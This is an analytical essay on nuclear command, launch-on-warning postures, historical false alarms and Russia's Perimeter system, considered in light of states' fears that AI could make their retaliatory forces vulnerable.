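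An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 300 Chinese silos would use 600 warheads, and it would have to hit the empty silos too unless it knew which ones were empty. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, which would mean it has gained this protection without giving up much control. The silos could also serve other purposes, such as giving China more leverage in a conflict over Taiwan.

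Some Chinese analysts fear that AI will endanger China's arsenal. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, summarises their argument that American AI could help locate China's land- and sea-based missiles, so that accurate long-range weapons could destroy them, and could also improve missile defences. The study he cites for this dates from 2025, years after construction of the silos began, so fear of AI probably did not start the expansion, though it may give China a reason to continue it.

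### Attacks on states without nuclear weapons

The best-known preventive attacks on nuclear programs were all against countries that did not yet have the bomb. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in June 1981 and a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again in February 2026.

In each case the attackers feared what a hostile government might do with a future bomb. None of these programs could have disarmed Israel or the United States, so the attacks are weak evidence about how a state would act if it feared losing its ability to retaliate. They are better evidence about the consequences of attacking. Neither Iraq nor Syria retaliated. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2025 and some at an American base in Qatar, which did real harm but far less than a nuclear response would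 have. Nuclear states showed restraint towards one another in 1954 and 1969, but not towards these targets, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The attacks also had different results. Syria did not rebuild its reactor. Iraq then pursued a much larger secret program, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 war. In Iran, the attackers struck again eight months later and this time also targeted the country's leaders.

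### North Korea and the killing of Iran's leaders

North Korea had prepared for an attack on its leaders years earlier. South Korea's military plans include Kill Chain, a concept for precision strikes on North Korean launchers before they can fire, and a companion plan for strikes on the North's leadership. When North Korea adopted a new nuclear law in September 2022, North Korean leader Kim Jong Un cited Kill Chain as a sign of a worsening situation, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*.

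North Korea's nuclear law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons but also plans for his loss. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, quotes a clause saying that if a hostile attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan drawn up in advance. She thinks the clause is meant to deter a decapitation attack, which American and South Korean forces have rehearsed, by showing that North Korea would still retaliate. The published wording doesn't mention a machine, and officers could follow such a plan by hand, so "automatically" may mean something closer to predelegation than to a dead hand.

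North Korea's 2022 law also makes a first strike easier. Its 2013 law limited nuclear use to deterring or answering an attack by a nuclear state, as CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* explains. The 2022 law allows use when leaders judge that a fatal attack on important targets is coming, or to take the initiative in a war. A frightened state may thus hedge against a disarming strike and adopt a policy of preemption at the same time. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, goes further and interprets the doctrine as an offensive strategy for coercing South Korea, backed by roughly 60 to 100 weapons and the capacity to add perhaps 7 to 18 a year.

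In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On February 28, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 officials. North Korea's parliament revised the constitution on March 23, and Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, connects the change with both events. Some reports claimed that the constitution now orders a nuclear strike if Kim dies. Fox News quoted an "updated provision" to that effect, but the quoted wording is nearly identical to the clause in the 2022 law.

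Article 89 of North Korea's revised constitution places nuclear forces under Kim's command and adds that he "may" delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation, so he can also choose not to, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). South Korea's government released the text in May, and Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* that Pyongyang published it in November. The constitution does not specify what officers should do if Kim dies before deciding whether to delegate, but the clause in the 2022 law covers that situation.

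Analysts disagree about how much changed. The Institute for the Study of War calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation and thinks Kim may fear that a single strike would leave his scattered launchers without orders. *Quick Take* (2026), from the North Korea website 38 North, argues that the article very probably publicises plans already in the 2022 law. That reading fits the timing better, because the automatic clause predates the attack on Iran by more than three years. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, calls Iran "the wake-up call" in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, but says the policy may have existed before.

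North Korea gave the most explicit publicly known response to the killings, but only in words. No outsider can check whether Kim has actually given anyone launch authority, and he has strong reasons not to, since an officer able to start a nuclear war might also be able to threaten him. Yuan, writing about China, instead uses the attack as an example of how deeply AI has entered military operations.

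### A short record of slow threats

These cases are few, and nearly all involved the United States or the Soviet Union. American and Soviet officials also studied one another for decades, so each decision influenced the next. American archives show in some detail why Eisenhower rejected preventive war, but the motives of Soviet, Chinese and North Korean leaders remain largely guesswork.

The record also omits the worst possible outcomes, because if fear had caused a nuclear war in 1954 or 1983, historians might not have survived to record it. The absence of such a war is therefore weaker evidence of nuclear states' caution than it seems.

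The feared capabilities also developed slowly. Eleven years passed between the first Soviet atomic test and the first Polaris patrol, and for most of that time the Soviet Union could not have destroyed the American bomber force in a surprise attack. American leaders could reject a preventive war in 1954 and still expect to have better protection before the danger peaked. A government that expected a rival's AI to threaten its submarines in two years would not have that much time, and no nuclear state has yet faced that situation.

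### A wargame about vulnerable command systems

Because real cases are rare, researchers have also studied the problem with simulated crises. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival, first in a mild crisis and then in a more severe one. In an interview with The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Schneider said she usually puts people in groups of four to six and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister.

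The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group learned that it could hack into the rival's nuclear command system, one that its own command system had a weakness, one both, and one neither. The researchers recorded whether teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, predelegated launch authority, automated launches, or attacked the rival's nuclear forces with conventional or nuclear weapons.

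Nuclear strategists have long worried that a state with a vulnerable command system will strike first. In the 1980s Ashton Carter, later the American defence secretary, warned that the superpowers might come to fear this vulnerability enough to seriously consider a first strike. Schneider and colleagues found no such immediate pressure towards preemptive nuclear use among the teams with this vulnerability. Those teams were more inclined to predelegate launch authority or automate launch, and their confidence that this solved the problem raised the risk of an accidental launch. The greatest danger came from teams that could hack the rival, because they became overconfident and attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively.

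If governments behave as the players did, a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate will usually hedge, and will tend to favor hedges that weaken its control over its nuclear weapons. The state with the technical advantage may be the more likely attacker, partly because a secret way into a rival's network works only until the rival finds and closes it. An attacker may therefore want to use it early in a crisis. A state whose AI found a rival's submarines could be similarly tempted to strike early if the rival might soon learn to hide them again.

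The game measured behaviour in a crisis, but a preventive attack on an AI program would probably come in peacetime, after months of planning. Players also knew that nobody would die. That could have made them more willing to attack, which would strengthen the finding that vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons. It could equally have made automation look safer than it is, because a team that automates its launch decision for a few hours doesn't face the yearly risk of an accident that a government would face for decades.

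The layout of a command system may also be a weakness. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a 2026 follow-up to the wargame, argues that highly centralised command posts make a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A rival that could disable one such post might cut off a whole arsenal, as South Korea's planners would hope to do by striking Pyongyang. Dividing the post's functions among several sites would make that harder. The leader would keep control if the sites only relayed orders, but letting each site issue its own would mean predelegating launch authority.

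## Launch on warning

A leader who does not want to share launch authority can plan to launch on warning. According to a 1968 history published by the National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified documents, the US Strategic Air Command called firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. The command ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles. The first warning radars gave only fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, and satellites made the option more practical in the early 1970s. Launch on warning entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

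### From detection to launch

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, reconstructed the response to a Russian land-based attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missile engines |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and any advisers they can reach |
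| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides |
| 17 to 20 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Silo missiles launch |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

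Satellites and radars work on different principles, so a fault or natural event that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. But the radar report may come late, and Knight-Boyle (2025) warns in *All the King's Weapons* that a president under this much pressure might order a launch before receiving it. The president might be in a car, with some advisers out of reach.

Blair's schedule gives the president about seven minutes to decide. If radar confirmation came at minute 15, the president would have both kinds of evidence for only the last two minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows at most two to three minutes for weighing the options, and notes that nobody could recall the order if the alarm then proved false. The president can choose from a book of prepared plans, which a former military aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu", or wait until the warheads land.

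A submarine close to the American coast would leave even less time. The Congressional Research Service estimates that its missiles might arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time of those fired from Russia, and could reach targets near the sea in about 10 minutes. Satellites would still detect the launch almost at once, and coastal radars would pick up the missiles within minutes.

In Blair's schedule, the last silo launch comes ten minutes after the president's order. If the flight took 15 minutes, the president would have to give the order by minute 5, one minute after the warning crews reported. If it took 10 minutes, the president would have to give the order as the submarine fired. The silos are far inland, so warheads would take longer to reach them than to reach Washington. A submarine attack would therefore be most useful for killing the president, or cutting communications, while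 slower missiles were on their way to the silos.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater warned in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground radars and command posts early in an attack, leaving the United States dependent on aircraft that had taken off in time. The country still keeps command aircraft that can send launch orders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes classified procedures that let an officer on board direct nuclear operations if the command posts on the ground are lost. If the president is dead, retaliation then depends on a form of predelegation.

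### What an early launch protects

Launch on warning mainly protects missiles in silos, since an American president who waited would still have the warheads on submarines at sea. In Blair's schedule, those submarines begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have started to land. Russia and China keep a larger share of their warheads on land than the United States does, so they would gain more from launching early.

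Launching early also helps against missile defences. For example, if defences stopped 90 percent of warheads, a state that waited and had 80 left would get 8 through, while one that launched 800 before the attack landed would get 80 through. A state worried about AI-designed interceptors might therefore want to fire as many missiles as possible at once.

Launch on warning depends on seeing the attack coming, and an adversary with advanced AI might avoid missiles that satellites can detect. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and destroyed long-range bombers on the ground, and Russia's missile-warning system did not help. If AI let a navy find a rival's submarines, the navy could sink them with torpedoes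 without triggering a satellite warning.

An attacker could also disable the warning system. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, called the main American warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". If they failed, the first evidence of a missile attack would come from radars between minutes 10 and 15. If crews then took three minutes to assess it, as in Blair's schedule, the president would have at most four minutes to decide, and perhaps none. Blinding the satellites would itself be a warning, but leaders would have to decide whether to launch on that alone.

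If an attacker paralysed the command system or killed the leaders first, even a perfect warning would not lead to a launch. An intruder might also corrupt the data. In Hays's scenario, a Russian first strike follows months of cyberattacks, including attempts to map weaknesses in nuclear command and to poison the data used to train AI systems.

Someone who deceived a state's warning sensors could hide a real attack or make the sensors show one that was not happening. A state has little reason to fake its own attack on a rival that would launch in response, but a third country or a terrorist group might want two nuclear powers to fight. An attacker could also cause repeated false alarms until the warning crews stopped believing them. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could have handled a real attack that came while they were still searching for the source of erroneous data.

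Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would give leaders more time to confer. The same software would also give intruders another target.

### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, showed a mass Soviet attack that included more than 200 submarine missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had loaded a training tape into a live computer. Other command posts received data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. Officers there noticed the conflict within a minute and concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false.

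Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert. But in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces put on higher alert. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but he also had better access to the records. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, which made officers more sceptical of the warning.

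The next alarms came from a faulty computer chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. In May and June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that on June 3 a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles, then 200 and, six minutes after the first display, 2,020 missiles. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific.

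Officers doubted the numbers from the start because the sensors showed nothing and the screens at different command posts did not agree. They still took 32 minutes to end the conference they had called, about as long as a land-based missile takes to arrive. The error returned on June 6 while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

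In an often-repeated account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken in the middle of the night and was about to call the president when he learned of the error. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. Hart and Goldwater put the June 3 alarm at 2:26 a.m., which fits Kimball's date.

A single Soviet officer stopped the alarm of September 26, 1983. Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one land-based missile and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles,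 and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Soviet radars had not confirmed the attack, but it was too early for them to do so. Petrov later said he had been only about half sure. Investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators saw an unidentified rocket rising off Norway. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* suggests that the general on duty may have feared a single American submarine missile, meant to disable Russian electronics with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. He passed the alert upward, and it activated the nuclear briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin,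 the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

The three men followed the rocket on their screens until they could tell from its path that it was not a threat to Russia. That took about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes less than they had to order a launch. Russian officials later said that the West had exaggerated the incident.

The American errors of 1979 and 1980 arose inside NORAD's computers and did not affect the sensors, so independent data from satellites and radars exposed them. In 1983 the Soviet satellites were wrong, and no second source could yet correct them. An adversary that could feed matching false data into both satellites and radars would remove the check that worked in the American cases.

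Petrov's reasoning could also fail in a real attack. He doubted the alarm because five missiles were too few for a first strike, while the Russian general in 1995 worried because one missile might be enough to blind the command system. Both inferences were reasonable. An attacker that expected its AI to disable most of its rival's nuclear forces might launch only a few missiles, and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did would then dismiss them as a false alarm.

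In 1979, officers took up to six minutes to reject a false warning of an attack that seemed to come largely from submarines. If the missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, a president would have had to order a launch by about minute 5 to get every silo missile away, possibly before the officers had finished checking.

### What the United States, Russia and China do now

The United States is deliberately vague about when it would launch. Hays distinguishes launching once a large attack is confirmed, launching after the first nuclear explosions on American or allied territory, and waiting until the attack is over. American plans include elements of all three, and an enemy cannot know which one a president would choose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of this posture stress that no rule requires a president to launch on warning and that American forces could withstand a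 first attack.

Critics want to remove the option to launch on warning so that a president would have to wait for better information. The Congressional Research Service also reports the opposing view, that no president would mistake unclear warning data for an all-out attack and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. This reply is more convincing in peacetime than in a crisis like the one in 1983, when leaders might already be expecting an attack.

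According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia's command system in the late 1990s was set up to obtain launch authority within ten minutes from the president, the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff. Only four of its more than a dozen warning satellites were still working. Russia has since rebuilt its radar network and launched new satellites. Its published policy allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia. In November 2024 Russia extended the policy to mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border, so the policy now covers some attacks that missile-warning satellites would miss.

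China may be joining them. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military describes a planned "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch its missiles before an attack could destroy them. Kristensen and colleagues summarise the evidence: China probably had five warning satellites by early 2025, it has practised launching on warning, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. In a November 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered it to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. Chinese reports did not specify whether the unit was nuclear.

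Kristensen and colleagues doubt that this amounts to a formal change of policy. They found no sign of widespread silo loading in commercial satellite images, though loading could have happened unseen. China might want warning and fast missiles mainly to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis, though not necessarily before impact. In April 2026 China told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it keeps its forces at a "moderate" level of alert and would respond if it "suffers a nuclear attack", which could mean it would wait until warheads had landed.

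China's warhead storage is better evidence of whether it can launch on warning than its satellites are. As long as China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, it has little to launch within 30 minutes of a surprise attack. Kristensen and colleagues think President Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers make him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. China could still mount them as a crisis developed, which would make launch on warning possible when the danger was greatest.

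### Whether fear of AI would spread the posture

Pimpale's prediction that frightened states will rely more on launching at the first warning is plausible. If AI made mobile launchers and submarines easier to find, fewer weapons would survive an attack and waiting would become riskier. A state that already had satellites and radars could respond just by changing its orders. Warning would also be useful to China because of where its silo fields are. Kristensen and colleagues note that the fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, so an attacker would probably need ballistic missiles, which satellites can detect, or stealth bombers, which satellites might miss.

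The main reply is that a state with hidden weapons does not need to launch quickly. Kristensen and colleagues argue that China does not need missiles on peacetime alert, because its launchers are spread through tunnels across vast mountain areas and even a large nuclear power could not destroy them all. They also think a larger arsenal might make Chinese leaders less worried that it would be destroyed, and so less likely to overreact.

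This reply is strong today, but it assumes that hidden forces will stay hidden, and a state worried about AI would doubt that. If an attacker could find those forces, the usefulness of launch on warning would depend on how it attacked. If it fired nuclear missiles at the areas where mobile launchers were hiding, their crews might get a warning and could launch before the missiles arrived. If it sank submarines with torpedoes or crippled the command system, there would be no missile launch to detect. Fear of AI is therefore a good reason to launch on warning only if the state expects AI to guide a detectable missile attack.

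Most nuclear states could not launch on warning. North Korea and Pakistan have no missile-warning satellites, and a missile from India could reach Pakistan within minutes. If these states feared an AI-enabled attack, they would be more likely to predelegate launch authority or automate launch, as the vulnerable teams did in Schneider and colleagues' wargame. The United States, Russia and China are best able to launch on warning, and two of them already have the option.

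Even in those states, leaders would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if they trusted that retaliation would follow the destruction of their capital. The Soviet Union built Perimeter partly to give its leaders that assurance.

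## How Russia's Perimeter system works

Perimeter is a Soviet-built system for ordering Russia's nuclear missiles to launch after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. Many people call the whole system the "Dead Hand", but some Soviet accounts use that name for only one part of it, which explains some of the disagreement about how automatic it is.

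### Why the Soviet Union built it

Soviet planners were more confident that their missiles would survive an attack than that a launch order would get through. In the late 1960s a government commission recommended that the country absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough for a disarming strike on Soviet silos. The planners rejected launch on warning, partly because Soviet radars would have detected incoming missiles too late to leave leaders much time. Retaliation therefore depended on someone being able to send a launch order after warheads had begun to land.

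The Soviet government ordered work on a command rocket in August 1974, according to the missile history website Missilery.info. NATO did not decide to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany until 1979, so fear of those missiles cannot have started the project, though it probably made it more urgent.

Commanders also worried about the people who would receive the order. Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which relies heavily on the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), says that in exercises many officers who got a launch order called headquarters to ask whether it was genuine. After an attack on Moscow, there might be nobody to answer. A rocket that fired the missiles by radio would not need their crews.

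Some planners wanted to remove people from the decision too, because they feared that human operators might have pangs of conscience, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Hoffman's book. In the design they favoured, computers would store the data on the attack and order retaliation by themselves. Soviet leaders eventually dropped it. Its replacement left the last step to fairly junior officers in underground bunkers, according to The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*. Podvig cites Soviet documents about a similar idea from the 1980s, an automatic mode that leaders would switch on only in times of danger, after telling the adversary. Too few leaders supported it, and the documents show that the command system never operated that way.

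The Soviet Union rehearsed the full sequence on November 13, 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a message that activated a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket took off and relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 flew from its silo to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

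Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* says that engineers finished the command rocket by March 1982 and that the system went on combat duty in January 1985. Hoffman also gives 1985, so that year is fairly secure. Writers who date Perimeter to the early 1980s may be counting from the rocket's completion. Smaller details are less certain. Blair identifies the command rocket in the 1984 exercise as a modified SS-20, while Military Review names a different model, the 15A11.

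### The chain of conditions

In peacetime, Podvig explains, Soviet combat systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Several things had to happen before Perimeter could send one:

1. The leaders give permission. If warning sensors report an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff connects the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff by conference call. They can send a "preliminary command", which allows launch orders to travel through the network and authorises a reserve command post to issue one later. They can stop the process here by withholding it.
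2. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The instruments measure light, radioactivity, ground shock and air pressure. Nobody decides anything at this step, but without explosions the process goes no further.
3. The reserve post loses contact with both the leaders and the main command post of the General Staff. If a leader can still reach the post, the decision stays with that leader, who can choose not to retaliate.
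4. Duty officers decide. In Hoffman's account a few officers sit in a deep, spherical concrete bunker, and they can launch the command rockets or refuse.
5. The command rockets take off and broadcast for about 30 minutes. There is no known way to recall the order after this.
6. The surviving missiles launch. Blair writes that the signal fires them without any action by local crews, including missiles on trucks, so a reluctant crew could not prevent it.

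The second step makes Perimeter very different from launch on warning. In 1983, the satellites Petrov was monitoring showed five missiles that did not exist. A similar false alarm might persuade frightened leaders to send the preliminary command, but without nuclear explosions the officers in the bunker would have no authority to launch.

The first and third steps are weaker safeguards. Podvig notes that the preliminary command is not a launch order, so leaders might send it fairly readily. The third step, silence from Moscow, can also happen because equipment decays. In January 1997 Russia's defence minister, Igor Rodionov, warned President Yeltsin that the bunkers and warning network were falling apart. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the central command system sometimes dropped into a neutral state in which it could not send commands. Perimeter's other launch conditions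 would still have to be met.

It is also unclear who can give the permission. Podvig writes that the preliminary command requires approval from the national leadership. The Federation of American Scientists and Blair say that the General Staff holds the launch codes, and the Federation adds that the General Staff could start a missile attack without political approval. If so, the first step depends on the General Staff's obedience as well as on a technical lock.

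### How automatic it is

Blair describes the most automatic version of Perimeter. He says that only a small team has to be present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that machines do the rest. They detect the explosions and the loss of contact, compose a launch order that includes the unlock codes, and send it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, which then launch automatically.

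Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on Perimeter, said the system relied on a person to make the critical decision. He had served in the first Soviet division of intercontinental missiles and visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. He called the duty officers a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse to launch even during a nuclear attack, because there would be no point if half the world was already gone. Hoffman, who interviewed him, also describes the officers as making a decision. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Hoffman as writing that once the conditions are met, the duty officers "could launch the command rockets".

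Blair, Yarynich and Hoffman agree on most of the launch sequence, including that leaders give permission first and that the surviving missiles respond to radio signals from the rockets. They differ over whether the people in the bunker are making a choice or following a checklist, which may depend as much on their training as on the system's design. Beudot cites Hoffman's worry that a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button. If Hoffman is right, an officer's legal freedom to refuse would make little practical difference.

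The names Perimeter and Dead Hand also cause confusion. Vitalii Kataev, a former defence industry adviser to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee, said in a 1995 interview that the Dead Hand was one of two triggers for the command rockets (discussed in Rijmenants, 2010, on a blog about the history of secret communications). Someone who calls the Dead Hand automatic and someone who says Perimeter needs an officer could therefore be describing different parts of the same system.

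The published accounts also rely on fewer independent witnesses than their number suggests. Hoffman relied on Yarynich, and Podvig cites a book by Yarynich for the conditions at the reserve post. Podvig concludes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the post's operators have. He is more confident that a launch would still need someone in the chain of command to assess the situation, because the documents show that leaders did not adopt the automatic mode. That evidence concerns the Soviet period, and Russia could have changed the arrangement since.

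### Whether it gives leaders time to wait

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who is sure retaliation will happen anyway can send the preliminary command and wait. If the alarm is false, there are no explosions and no missiles launch.

The effect could be large. Suppose leaders think a warning has a chance q of being real, and consider launching on a false alarm just as bad as failing to retaliate against a real attack. Let h be the chance that retaliation would still work if they waited. Launching immediately is better only if q is greater than 1/(2 − h). With h at 0.2, launching is better once they are about 56 percent sure the warning is real. With h at 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. The figures are invented, and most leaders would presumably think starting a nuclear war by mistake was worse than failing to retaliate, which would raise both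 thresholds.

Yarynich's two claims for Perimeter conflict, however. Its officers can prevent a mistaken launch only if they might refuse to carry it out, but leaders will wait calmly only if they expect the officers to obey. If leaders thought the officers had an even chance of refusing, h would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the threshold would fall from 91 percent to 65 percent. The planners who wanted a fully automatic system understood this problem, but their solution would have removed the people who might notice an error.

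Perimeter may also have changed less than Yarynich believed. According to Podvig, Soviet procedure already called for waiting until explosions confirmed an attack, and Soviet forces were under little pressure to fire their missiles before losing them. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, however, the Soviet missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that the basic Soviet posture was preemption, because well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could survive an attack and respond effectively. If Surikov was right, Soviet leaders badly needed reassurance. But his doubts covered the missiles and launch systems as well as communications, and a command rocket cannot launch destroyed missiles, so Perimeter could have provided only part of that reassurance.

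Viktor Yesin, a retired general who was chief of staff of Russia's missile forces from 1994 to 1996, said in a 2018 interview that Perimeter was working, but that by the time it acted Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a news report of the interview. Yesin also said that if the United States based new missiles in Europe, Russia would have to abandon retaliation for a doctrine of preemptive strikes. The Russian military commentator Viktor Murakhovsky thought this recommendation was premature because any such American deployment was a long way off.

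Soviet planners had been prepared to accept heavy losses. Podvig cites a document in which the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If a government only wants to make an attack suicidal, destroying 80 targets is enough, and a system that guarantees the launch order gives it a good reason to wait before launching. A government that wants to limit the damage to itself, or doubts that even 15 percent would survive, benefits much less from Perimeter.

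Perimeter can make Soviet or Russian leaders more patient even if it is secret, since only they need to believe in it. But it can deter a decapitation attack only if the attacker knows that killing the leaders will not prevent retaliation. In a 2012 West Hawaii Today column published after Yarynich's death, the writer recalls him calling the secrecy "utter stupidity" for this reason. In the tense years after 1985, an American planner who thought a strike on Moscow might prevent retaliation would have been wrong, and the Soviet Union had said nothing to correct the mistake.

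Public knowledge of Perimeter dates largely from Blair's article in October 1993, almost nine years after the system went on duty. Podvig doubts that Moscow would have achieved much by explaining the system during the Cold War, because American officials had been very sceptical of the Soviet pledge in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Still, a vague warning that retaliation did not depend on Moscow would have had little downside, and an American planner could have hesitated without fully believing it.

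### The American systems

The United States also built a rocket to carry launch orders. From 1967 to 1991, as part of the Emergency Rocket Communications System, the Air Force kept radio transmitters in place of warheads on a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri. On orders from higher command, a crew would record a message into the transmitter and launch the missile, which would broadcast it to bombers, missile crews and command aircraft across a large part of the Northern Hemisphere. The people who heard it still had to check its codes and carry out the order. The system had no sensors to detect an attack and could not issue an order that a person had not given.

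Airborne command posts performed a similar role. Under a program called Looking Glass, the US Air Force always had one in the air with a general or admiral on board from February 1961 until July 1990. From 1967, officers on these aircraft could launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the underground launch centres were out of action. The United States has long been able to bypass its silo crews, as Perimeter does, but a crew on the aircraft has to turn the keys.

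Blair regarded predelegation as the real American counterpart to Perimeter because commanders could order retaliation under much the same conditions. He presumed in 1993 that they still had this authority.

A senior commander with predelegated authority can question a report, consult others, or choose a smaller response. The officers in Perimeter's bunker have much less information and, as far as anyone knows, can only launch or refuse. But an American commander decides alone whether the conditions for using that authority exist, a danger Bundy pointed out to Kennedy in 1961. Perimeter's officers cannot act until instruments have registered explosions and the lines to Moscow have failed. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch by the command system as a whole to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though outsiders cannot check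 whether it met this standard.

### What is known of its present state

The best evidence that Perimeter still exists is Yesin's 2018 statement that it was functioning and had "even improved". As a former chief of staff, he was well placed to know the system as it was in the 1990s, but he had left that post more than twenty years earlier and did not say what had improved. He was also warning the United States against a missile deployment, which gave him a reason to make Russian retaliation sound certain. Russian Defense Policy notes that he did not describe how the system is activated or mention any sensors, and that some writers believe the sensors never became part of Perimeter.

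A retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, gave a conflicting account in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, writing that Russia took Perimeter off duty in June 1995 under the START I arms control treaty. Russian Defense Policy, which summarises the article, puts a question mark beside the claim. Timoshenko may have meant that Russia retired one type of command rocket, since Blair wrote in 1993 that some were in silos and others on trucks. Yesin's later statement makes a complete shutdown less likely.

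In November 2020, President Putin told officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command and control systems, however advanced they already were, according to The Moscow Times (2020). The article mentions Perimeter as background, based on earlier reports, but Putin's quoted remarks do not name it.

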